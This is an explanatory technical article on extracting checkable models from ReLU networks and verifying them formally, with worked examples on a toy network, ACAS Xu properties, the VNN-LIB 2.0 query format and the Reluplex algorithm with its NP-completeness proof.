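# Extracting Checkable Behavioural Models from Feed-Forward Neural Networks

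## What a behavioural model of a feed-forward network is

A feed-forward neural network is a function that turns a list of input numbers into one or more output numbers by passing them through a sequence of layers, without loops or memory. Engineers use such networks to classify images, approximate slow simulations and choose control actions. For example, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined the ACAS Xu networks, 45 small networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. These networks take in the speed and course of two aircraft and output advice to turn or carry on. Training sets the numbers inside a network automatically from examples. Nobody writes down the resulting function, and inspecting the numbers reveals almost nothing about what the network will do over a given range of inputs.

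A behavioural model is an exact or approximate description of that input-output function that a person or program can use to decide questions about the network's behaviour. The question is usually whether the network has a certain property, meaning that every input that meets one condition yields an output that meets another. Katz and colleagues, for example, proved that a sufficiently distant intruder always leads to the advisory "clear of conflict". Testing can find violations of a property, but only a proof can rule them out, because the inputs are real numbers and no test suite covers them all. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) traces such proofs for ordinary software back to work on program logic in the late 1960s.

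### Layers, weights and the ReLU

Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies every value from the layer before it by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum z through an activation function. The networks treated here use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, z): it leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one by zero. A neuron is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. If the matrix Wᵢ holds the weights of layer i and the vector bᵢ its biases, the layer computes

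hᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), starting from h₀ = x,

and the output layer usually leaves out the ReLU. Without an activation function the layers would collapse into a single linear formula plus a constant, however many of them there were, as Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, point out. Everything more complicated that a ReLU network does comes from neurons switching between on and off.

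A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = h1 + h2.

The network's weights are all 1 or −1, and its biases are all 0. Both inputs range from −1 to 1, so the domain is the square [−1,1]². The input (0.5, 0.25) gives h1 = 0.75 and h2 = 0.25, so y = 1. The input (−0.5, 0.75) gives h1 = 0.25 and h2 = 0, so y = 0.25.

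### A table that describes the network exactly

The activation pattern of an input is the list of which neurons are on and which are off. Once the pattern is fixed, nothing non-linear remains: every ReLU either passes its sum through or outputs zero. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, express this with a diagonal matrix D that has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. For one hidden layer the network becomes

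y = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

which multiplies out to a matrix times x plus a constant. A deeper network has one such D per layer, and the multiplication works in the same way.

The pattern also determines where the formula applies. Each neuron contributes one inequality, z > 0 if it is on and z ≤ 0 if it is off. Once the pattern of the earlier layers is fixed, z is a linear formula in the inputs. The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form a linear region, a convex set with flat sides. In the example, when only h1 is on, the formula multiplies out to y = x1 + x2, and the two inequalities are x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0. Doing the same for the other three patterns completes the table.

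| Pattern | Inputs to which it applies | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | y = 2x1 |
| Only h1 on | x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | y = x1 + x2 |
| Only h2 on | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | y = x1 − x2 |
| Both off | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | y = 0 |

The regions are four triangles that meet at the centre of the box, each covering a quarter of it. Here the table even shrinks to one line. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, and since |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2| is always twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|, the network computes

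y = x1 + max(|x1|, |x2|).

The exact range of the output y is therefore 0 to 2, where y is 0 throughout the "both off" triangle and 2 along the whole edge x1 = 1.

Every ReLU network has a table of this kind, so an exact behavioural model always exists. Conversely, any continuous piecewise linear function can be represented by some ReLU network, according to a theorem of Arora and co-workers that Huchette and colleagues recount.

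Region counts in the literature can differ because papers define regions differently. Different patterns can lead to the same formula. For example, Katz and colleagues use a toy network with one input and two hidden neurons. Its output always equals its input, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, so it has two regions when counted by pattern but only one when counted by formula. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in published work. Their six-neuron illustration has seven regions under one definition and three under another, while the example network has four under all six. Verification tools mostly work with patterns, because a program can find the pattern for any input by running the network once.

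### Why the table is rarely usable

With n neurons there are 2ⁿ conceivable patterns. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Most conceivable patterns never occur, partly because each first-layer neuron divides the input space along a straight boundary. Three straight lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, so three first-layer neurons with two inputs cannot produce all eight patterns. In general, n first-layer neurons with d inputs produce at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) regions, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n. Deeper layers restrict the patterns further. For example, if every neuron in one layer is off, the next layer receives only zeros, so it can have only one pattern.

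The number of regions can nevertheless grow exponentially with depth. Huchette and colleagues describe a network with a single input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer, whose weights make each layer fold the interval into a zigzag of four straight segments. Feeding the zigzag into a copy of itself gives 16 segments, and L layers give 4ᴸ. Ten layers, or 40 neurons, therefore produce over a million regions.

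Those weights are hand-picked, and trained networks seem to have far fewer regions. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved an upper bound on the average number of regions per unit of input volume in networks with random weights. The bound leads to a rule of thumb that a network with n neurons and d inputs has about nᵈ/d! regions in total, regardless of depth. They then tried to exceed this number by training networks to memorise randomly labelled points, a task on which extra regions should help. The count rose, but never by more than a small constant factor.

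This is reassuring about depth but much less so about the number of inputs, which is in the exponent. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) enumerated every region of small networks trained on synthetic data. Its averages for layers of 16 neurons are as follows:

| Hidden layers | Conceivable patterns | Regions, 4 inputs | Regions, 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
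| 1 | 65,536 | 2,517 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 4.3 billion | 42,000 | 269,000 |
| 3 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 223,000 | 1.8 million |
| 4 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 624,000 | 5.0 million |

For the network in the bottom row, fewer than one conceivable pattern in a trillion occurs, but its table still has millions of rows. The rule of thumb is fairly accurate here. For 64 neurons, it predicts about 700,000 regions with four inputs and 9 million with five. For a network with 128 neurons and eight inputs, trained on Californian house prices, Gaines and Bi abandoned full enumeration at 8 million regions. The rule would put the total near 1.8 trillion, but this network is so far beyond the measured cases that the figure is only a guess at the order of magnitude.

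Gaines and Bi proved that, outside degenerate choices of weights, a region has at most 2d sides on average, whatever the network's width and depth, so a typical row needs few inequalities. To find which ones, their algorithm solves a small optimisation problem for each neuron in each region to check whether that neuron's boundary touches the region. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting the regions exactly, and therefore the table's rows, is intractable even for one hidden layer, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty. With two hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to tell whether the network computes anything more than a single linear formula.

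Explicit tables are useful when the inputs are few or the domain is small. In *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, Vincent and Schwager (2022) present a tool that starts from one region, finds its neighbours, and continues until it has covered the domain. A random network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons had 166 regions. Their largest case, an aircraft-taxiing system with a network in the control loop, had about 100,000, and they report that networks of a few hundred neurons can reach a million within a specified input set. Because the tool finishes one region at a time, it can stop at the first violation.

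A single row takes little computation and may be enough to explain a single decision. In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) run the network once on the input, write down the inequalities that define the region containing it, and delete the redundant ones. To explain why the network did not choose some other action, they search outwards through neighbouring regions until they find one where it does. They consider computing the full table generally infeasible, even for small networks. A partial table is exact for the regions it covers, but it cannot support a claim about every input.

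### Exact encodings, sound abstractions and fitted surrogates

Practitioners usually can't obtain the complete table, so they rely on methods that may be sound, complete, or both. A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it is asked about. Urban and Miné require all formal methods to be sound but allow a tool to be incomplete. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound.

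Two claims about the example network show how the options differ: that y never exceeds 3, which is true, and that y never exceeds 1.8, which is false because y reaches 2.

An exact encoding passes the network's equations to a solver, so nobody has to write out the table. Each neuron contributes its linear sum and a choice between on and off, and the solver searches for a set of choices, with a matching input, that violates the claim. It would report that no such input exists for the bound of 3, but would return one, such as (1, 0), for the bound of 1.8. With a suitable solver the method is sound and complete, and unlike the table, it can often rule out large groups of patterns together. In the worst case it must still check up to 2ⁿ patterns, and Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. The result also applies to the network as a formula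 over real numbers, while computers run it in rounded arithmetic. Urban and Miné count this among the limitations that a tool's developers have to state openly.

Abstraction makes verification faster but leaves some true properties unproved. An abstraction is a simpler object that stands in for the network, built so that specified conclusions about it also hold for the network. The usual kind is an over-approximation, which allows every behaviour of the network and possibly more. In the example, h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2. If we ignore that they depend on the same inputs, we can conclude only that y lies between 0 and 4. This proves the upper bound of 4, but not the true bound of 3, because the interval contains values such as 3.5 that no input produces. A violation that occurs in the abstraction but not in the network is called a spurious counterexample. The interval also cannot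 settle the claim about 1.8. It contains larger values, but only running the network on an actual input can show that one of them occurs. An over-approximation alone can therefore prove properties but not refute them. When an abstraction is too imprecise to settle a property, refinement makes it more precise but takes more computation. *A Literature Review on Verification and Abstraction of Neural Networks* (Kanav, Křetínský and Rieder, 2025) surveys a decade of this work, which aims to make verification feasible for larger networks.

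A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a linear formula or a decision tree, fitted to the network's outputs. The least-squares linear fit to the example over the whole box is y ≈ x1 + 2/3. Its fidelity, meaning how closely it agrees with the network, looks respectable, since it accounts for 86% of the variance in the output. But its largest value is about 1.67, so the claim that y never exceeds 1.8 is true of the surrogate and false of the network. The surrogate also omits x2, which affects the output in half of the box, and at x1 = −1 it predicts a negative output, which the network never produces. Even a flawless solver would not help, because it would prove claims about the surrogate instead of the network. Urban and Miné note that model checking in general gives guarantees about the model, not the original system. Woods and colleagues similarly object to explaining a control policy through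 a distilled copy, which need not reflect how the original decides.

Surrogates are still useful because people can read them and use them to find properties to check. A surrogate also carries a guarantee if its error has a proven bound. In the example, the error is max(|x1|, |x2|) − 2/3, which never exceeds 2/3 in absolute value. The linear formula plus or minus 2/3 is therefore an over-approximation. Its highest value is about 2.33, which proves the bound of 3.

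### Networks inside a loop

All of these models describe a function. A feed-forward network has no memory, so the same input gives the same output whatever came before. A state machine (a set of states with rules for moving between them) can describe the network only together with an environment that feeds its outputs back, and the states then belong to the environment. Suppose that x1 is the position of an object, x2 stays fixed, and the environment subtracts y from x1 at each step. The new position is −max(|x1|, |x2|). The network outputs 0 there, so the object comes to rest after one step from any starting point in the box. If the environment adds y instead, an object that starts at (0.5, 0) moves to x1 = 1.5, outside the box. The network and its four-row table are the same in both cases. Vincent and Schwager analyse such a loop for the taxiing aircraft, where the 100,000 or so regions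 describe the whole closed loop. A network can also take the place of the environment, as in their pendulum example, where the network is a learned model of how the pendulum moves under a given torque.

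## Stating the property to be checked

A solver cannot work with a wish such as "the network never gives dangerous advice". It needs formulas, and it works by searching for a counterexample, so whoever wants to prove a property has to write down its opposite. P describes the inputs the property is about, and Q describes the outputs that would violate it. The verification query is whether there is an input x such that

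P(x) and Q(N(x)),

where N(x) is the network's output for x. SAT means that such an input exists, and solvers normally return it. UNSAT means that there is none, so the property holds. For the earlier claim that the example network's output never exceeds 1.8, P is −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, and Q is y > 1.8. The answer is SAT; with 3 in place of 1.8, it is UNSAT.

### One ACAS Xu property in full

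ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft on horizontal manoeuvres to avoid collisions. Its developers first built a lookup table from sensor measurements to advice, but the table takes more than 2 GB, and they were concerned about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks that could replace the table need less than 3 MB. Katz and colleagues point out that earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out faults at inputs between those simulated.

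The system has seven inputs. The developers restricted two of them to fixed values: the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). They trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five inputs as continuous numbers and passes them through six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total. It outputs a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

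The third of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote down requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. The right-hand column below is P. Where the property leaves a limit open, the column uses the full range listed in the documentation from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB.

| Input | Full range | Range in property 3 |
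|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft | 1,500 to 1,800 ft |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to own heading (θ) | −π to π | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Intruder's heading, relative to own heading (ψ) | −π to π | 3.10 to π |
| Own speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 980 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 960 to 1,200 ft/s |

If s0 is the score for "clear of conflict" and s1 to s4 are the other scores, Q is

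s0 ≤ s1 and s0 ≤ s2 and s0 ≤ s3 and s0 ≤ s4.

Katz and colleagues ran this query on 42 of the networks, and every answer was UNSAT. They left out the three for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft had at least 60 seconds before losing vertical separation, presumably because "clear of conflict" can be good advice in those cases.

### Turning a compound condition into one inequality

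Some verification methods accept only one output and one threshold, whereas Q here has four inequalities. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, get round this by adding a few neurons to the end of the network. To express "y2 > y1 or y2 > y3", they add

t1 = ReLU(y2 − y1), t2 = ReLU(y2 − y3), z = t1 + t2.

Neither t1 nor t2 can be negative, so z > 0 exactly when at least one of the two inequalities holds.

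Property 3 needs "and" instead of "or", but a similar sum works. Let z = ReLU(s0 − s1) + ReLU(s0 − s2) + ReLU(s0 − s3) + ReLU(s0 − s4). Each term is zero exactly when its inequality in Q holds, so Q becomes z ≤ 0. This adds four ReLUs to the existing 300.

Benchmark designers have used the same technique for conditions that their file format could not express. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a power-grid benchmark whose networks contain the sines and cosines needed to calculate how badly a predicted solution violates the physical constraints. In another benchmark, the property compares the output with a formula involving the inputs, so extra connections carry the inputs to the output layer.

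### The main families of property

Property 3 is an input-output range property, which limits the outputs over a box of inputs. Writing such a property requires knowledge of the application. The other common families of properties compare outputs with each other and require less such knowledge.

A network is locally robust at an input x, for a distance δ, if it assigns the same class to every x′ whose coordinates are each within δ of the corresponding coordinates of x. With more than two classes, Q is a disjunction ("or"), since the network may assign a counterexample to any of the other classes. Some researchers instead limit how much the output values can change.

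Global robustness removes the fixed input. Katz and colleagues encode it with two copies of the network, one taking x as input and the other x′. P requires x and x′ to lie within δ of each other, and Q requires some output to differ between the copies by more than ε. The query has twice as many neurons, and the search is not confined to a small region. The query compares output values because a global ban on class changes would fail for any network that assigns at least two classes in a connected domain, since there are always inputs arbitrarily close together on either side of the boundary. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, mention a compromise called confidence-based robustness, which permits class changes only near the boundary.

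Monotonicity means that raising a chosen input, with the others fixed, never lowers the output (or never raises it, depending on the application). The verification query again uses two copies of the network. Ladner and colleagues list monotonicity among the requirements for networks that estimate how many records a database query will return, where a broader query cannot match fewer records.

Two networks are ε-equivalent if their outputs on the same input never differ by more than ε. A weaker form of equivalence requires only that they choose the same class. Engineers need this check after retraining a network or quantising it (storing its numbers at lower precision). A tool built for single networks can do the check if the user first merges the two into a "product network", but *Revisiting Differential Verification* notes that early work found this inefficient because the over-approximations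 accumulate.

The example network can illustrate all four if its class is "high" when y > 0.5 and "low" otherwise:

| Property | What the solver searches for | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness at (0.5, 0.25), δ = 0.2 | A "low" input within 0.2 | UNSAT: y is at least 0.6 |
| Local robustness at (0.5, 0.25), δ = 0.3 | A "low" input within 0.3 | SAT: (0.2, 0.1) gives 0.4 |
| Global robustness, δ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 | Two inputs within 0.1 whose outputs differ by more than 0.2 | UNSAT |
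| Output never falls as x1 rises | Same x2, larger x1, smaller y | UNSAT |
| Output never falls as x2 rises | Same x1, larger x2, smaller y | SAT: (0, −1) gives 1, (0, 0) gives 0 |
| 0.05-equivalence to a copy with h1 = ReLU(x1 + 0.9x2) | An input on which the two differ by more than 0.05 | SAT: (1, 1) gives 2 and 1.9 |

### The VNN-LIB format

Researchers exchange these queries in a text format called VNN-LIB. The trained network is stored in a separate file, usually in the ONNX format, and the solver reads both. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, has used these two formats together for years.

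Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB was little more than a list of inequalities on numbered inputs and outputs. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues, robustness around one image takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. The user also had to negate the property by hand. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes more serious faults in the earlier version. It had no formal grammar, so solvers accepted incompatible variants of it. It had no way to specify number types and no defined mathematical meaning. It also allowed only one network per query, so to check global robustness, users had to merge two copies of the network into one file, which was then no longer the file that would be deployed.

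Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the replacement in December 2025, in time for the 2026 competition. A query now declares its networks, with the type and shape of every input and output, and then lists its assertions. After a line giving the version, the monotonicity query for x1 in the example network looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
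  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= U[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

Counting starts at zero, so X[0] is x1. The query is satisfiable if some choice of X and U makes every assertion true. The line "equal-to f" declares g to be the same network as f, so a solver can reuse bounds derived for one copy on the other. The keyword "isomorphic-to" is for retrained or quantised networks, which have the same structure but different weights. A type checker rejects comparisons between numbers of different types. The type "real" explicitly allows the solver to treat the network as a function over real numbers, although the deployed program will round. Roy and colleagues also formalised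 the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that it is consistent.

All 24 benchmarks in the competition's regular track came in both versions, and four others came only in version 2.0. Two of those four, one on monotonicity and one on isomorphic networks, use ACAS Xu networks and have 50 queries each. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of these two from their proposers, so their report does not state the exact properties. Most tools could read most of the new files, and used version 1.0 when a file contained a construct they did not support.

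### When the formula misses the meaning

A solver checks only the query it is given, which may differ from what its user meant to check. Property 3 covers a tiny box of inputs, although it sounds like a general rule about head-on encounters. At those speeds the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they are less than a second from meeting. The property does not cover an intruder a mile away, or one flying at half the speed. The box takes up about one part in 40 million of the volume of a network's input space. Volume is a poor measure of importance, and some of the other nine properties cover much more, but anything outside the ten properties' boxes remains unchecked.

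The heading condition is also narrower than the wording. An intruder flying the opposite way has ψ = π, which is the same direction as −π, so a heading of −3.12 is as close to head-on as 3.12. P includes only the positive headings. The positive and negative cases are mirror images, but a trained network's outputs for them may not be. In another property, Katz and colleagues wrote an angle condition as two intervals, one positive and one negative.

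The output a property requires can also be wrong. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the fault was in the specification. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

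For many tasks, nobody can write the full property. For example, no formula defines which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the usual substitute is to specify the network's behaviour only in a small region around each training example. If the network misclassifies the example, a local robustness proof shows only that it makes the same mistake throughout the region.

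The safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, has this difficulty with language. Its networks classify sentences, for instance by recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Another model first turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it, and drew the smallest box around the embeddings. The property to be checked is that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. This is meant to cover every way of asking the question, but the box may leave out rephrasings that nobody generated. It also contains points far from any variant (a 30-dimensional box has over a billion corners), and those may correspond to a sentence with another meaning or to no sentence.

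If P is too narrow, a proof leaves real cases uncovered. If P is too wide, a proof still covers them, but a counterexample may be an input that never occurs. Suppose that x2 in the example is a switch that is either −1 or 1. Then y ≥ 1 whenever x1 ≥ 0. If P allows every x2 from −1 to 1, the solver finds (0, 0), where y = 0 and the switch is halfway between its two positions. Cordeiro and colleagues discuss the same problem with a yes/no input encoded as 0 or 1. Listing the permitted values separately is exact, but each additional "or" makes the query much harder to solve, so people commonly use the whole interval.

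The most misleading case is a P that no input satisfies. If someone enters property 3's heading in degrees, as ψ ≥ 177, while the file also limits ψ to at most π, the assertions contradict each other. The query is then UNSAT for every network and every Q, so a solver reports the property as proved. Running the query without Q catches this error, because the result should be SAT if some input satisfies P. Unit errors are a practical risk with ACAS Xu. MathWorks notes that the competition's copies of the networks require shifted and rescaled inputs and outputs, so the numbers in the table above must be converted before they go into those queries.

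### The case for better specification languages

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that the field has put efficient algorithms first and treated language support as secondary, and that connecting a formal property to its intended meaning is now a central challenge. They divide a complete proof into three steps:

1. The network has some property on vectors of numbers.
2. Any network with that property, together with the code that converts real objects into vectors and outputs into decisions, has the wanted property on real objects.
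3. Any component with that second property makes the whole program safe.

Verification tools carry out only the first step. For ACAS Xu, the second step would cover units, angles and the choice among the 45 networks, and the third step would show that following the advice prevents collisions. Katz and colleagues left that proof to future work.

Two languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, address parts of this. CAISAR lets a user write one specification, attach it to data sets and several networks, and send it to many solvers. In Vehicle, the user states the property in terms of the problem and specifies the conversion to and from vectors, and a compiler produces the low-level queries. Vehicle can also export the result to Agda for a proof about the surrounding program, but it connects to far fewer solvers. Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of both languages, compared eight existing tools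 on five features, including rigorous semantics and support for the conversion step, and found that none had all five.

Their case is convincing for clerical errors, since a compiler can negate a property, convert units and generate thousands of inequalities more reliably than a person can. The case is weaker as a claim about the main obstacle, because a language cannot provide a definition that nobody has. A Vehicle user still has to decide which embeddings count as the same question. A type checker can reject a vector of the wrong length, but it would accept 3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ π because the formula is well formed.

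## Deciding a property exactly: Reluplex and its successors

We can answer a query directly from the example network's four-row table. Suppose the claim is that y never exceeds 2.5. Within each linear region, y is a linear formula and the borders are linear inequalities, so finding the largest y is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of variables. The four maxima are 2 for "both on", 2 for "only h1 on" (at the corner (1, 1)), 2 for "only h2 on" (at (1, −1)) and 0 for "both off". None exceeds 2.5, so the query y > 2.5 is UNSAT.

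This method is sound and complete, but it needs one linear program per pattern, or 2ⁿ for n neurons. General-purpose SMT solvers, which decide whether formulas over a theory such as linear arithmetic can be satisfied, have the same difficulty when given each ReLU as a plain choice between on and off. Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to delay that choice as long as possible, in the hope that most neurons never need it.

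### Simplex with a repair step for ReLUs

The name stands for "ReLU with simplex". Simplex is the classic algorithm for linear programs, and Reluplex uses the part of it that looks for any solution at all, without optimising anything. It keeps three things:

- a lower and an upper bound for every variable;
- an assignment, which gives every variable a current value;
- a tableau, which is a list of equations that express some variables (the basic ones) in terms of the others (the non-basic ones).

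The assignment always satisfies the equations but may violate the bounds. Simplex repairs violations with two operations. An update changes a non-basic variable and recomputes the basic variables that depend on it. A pivot rearranges an equation to swap the roles of a basic and a non-basic variable, so that the former basic variable can be updated. If a basic variable is out of bounds and no non-basic variable can move it in the right direction without leaving its own bounds, the problem has no solution.

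To check whether x1 + x2 can reach 3 in the example's input box, simplex introduces s = x1 + x2 with a lower bound of 3. Two pivots give s = 3, x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, which puts x2 above its maximum. Lowering x2 would require lowering s or raising x1, but s is already at its minimum and x1 at its maximum, so the answer is UNSAT.

Reluplex represents each neuron by two variables, z for the input to the ReLU and h for its output. The linear equations connect z to the previous layer and h to the next one. The tableau contains no link between z and h, so Reluplex keeps a separate list of pairs that must eventually satisfy h = max(0, z). It lets the assignment violate these constraints temporarily, as simplex allows violated bounds. To repair a broken pair, it either sets h to max(0, z) or changes z to match h, pivoting first if both variables are basic. If this pushes other variables out of bounds,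 Reluplex then repairs those. It reports SAT when all bounds and all pair constraints hold at once.

### A run that needs no case split

Katz and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on their toy network, whose output y always equals its input x. The query is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. The equations are

a1 = z1 − x, a2 = z2 + x, a3 = y − h1 + h2,

where a1, a2 and a3 are auxiliary variables with both bounds set to 0, which forces the equations to hold as intended. (The paper prints −h2 in the third equation. That would make the output |x| instead of x, but on this query the two agree and h2 stays at 0 throughout.) At the start a1, a2 and a3 are basic and every value is 0.

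| Step | x | y | z1 | z2 | h1 | h2 | a1 | a2 | a3 | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Update y to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a3 is not 0 |
| Pivot a3 with h1, update a3 to 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | h1 is not max(0, z1) |
| Update z1 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | a1 is not 0 |
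| Pivot a1 with x, update a1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | a2 is not 0 |
| Pivot a2 with z2, update a2 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

In the fifth row, a2 becomes 0.5 because the pivot has replaced x in a2's equation with z1 − a1. The final row satisfies every bound and both ReLUs. Reluplex therefore returns SAT, with x = 0.5 as the witness, without having had to fix in advance which neurons were on.

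### Splitting, tighter bounds and conflict analysis

Repairs alone can go on forever, particularly when no solution exists. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair, and after the fifth it splits the query into one case with the neuron on (z ≥ 0) and one with it off (z ≤ 0). Katz and colleagues chose five by experiment. Reluplex is complete because any finite limit guarantees that the search ends. In the worst case, it splits on every neuron and is left with ordinary linear programs. It is sound because pivots and updates never change which assignments solve the equations, and any solution before a split also lies in at least one of the two cases.

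Between repairs, Reluplex tightens bounds. For example, if x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, the equation z1 = x1 + x2 limits z1 to between −2 and 2. In general, Reluplex calculates the largest possible value of a basic variable by taking the upper bound of every variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of every variable with a negative one. If the bounds show that z is always positive or always negative, the neuron is settled and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled all the others.

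In the two-input example with the query y ≥ 2.5, the initial bounds allow h1 and h2 up to 2 each and therefore y up to 4, so there is no contradiction yet. Suppose neuron 1 is the first to reach five repairs, so Reluplex splits on it. If neuron 1 is off, y equals h2, which is at most 2, and this case is closed. If it is on, the bounds still allow y up to 4, and Reluplex may have to split on neuron 2 as well. With neuron 2 off, y equals h1, which is at most 2. With both on, y = 2x1, which is also at most 2. Reluplex reaches UNSAT after three cases instead of four. The reduction is trivial here, but in a large network, closing a case near the top of the search removes all the patterns below it.

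Conflict analysis, a standard technique in SAT solvers (programs that decide formulas over true/false variables), saves further work. When a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, Reluplex identifies which splits caused the contradiction. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused it, Reluplex can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth at once without exploring their other halves.

The implementation used floating-point numbers, so rounding error could in principle affect a verdict. Computing with exact fractions would have avoided this, but it is usually at least ten times slower.

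### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved NP-completeness by showing how to turn any 3-SAT formula into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three variables or negated variables to be true, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. A method that decided properties quickly for all networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP.

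The construction uses 1 for true and 0 for false, with one network input per variable:

| Logic | Part of the network |
|---|---|
| not X | 1 − x |
| q1 or q2 or q3 | 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) |
| all n clauses hold | the sum of the n clause outputs, which the query requires to equal n |

The ReLU in the disjunction gadget keeps the output at exactly 1 whether one, two or three of the literals are true. Without it, a clause with three true literals could make up for an unsatisfied one. Take the formula

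(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

With all four variables false, the clause outputs are 0, 1 and 1, and the sum is 2. With B and C true, all three outputs are 1 and the sum is 3, so this input satisfies the query.

A network's inputs are real numbers, and a query made of linear inequalities cannot directly restrict an input to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues tried to force each input x close to 0 or 1 by adding a gadget that computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), for a small ε, and requiring its output to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, showed that this fails because every x from 0 to 1 passes. At x = 2ε, for example, the gadget outputs 0, which is allowed. The query can therefore have a solution when the formula has none. The clauses "A or A or A" and "not A or not A or not A" contradict each other, but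 x = 0.5 makes both clause outputs equal to 1.

Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof with a gadget that computes

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½.

This is |x − ½| − ½, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. They note that Katz and colleagues had fixed the fault in a later version of their own paper.

Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the other half of the proof, which has to show that a guessed solution can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing the input and running the network on it, but did not show that a suitable input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU and can be checked with one linear program, as in the naive method at the start of this section. Standard results on linear programs then limit the number of digits needed. The argument also implies that the problem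 can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, however many inputs and purely linear neurons there are.

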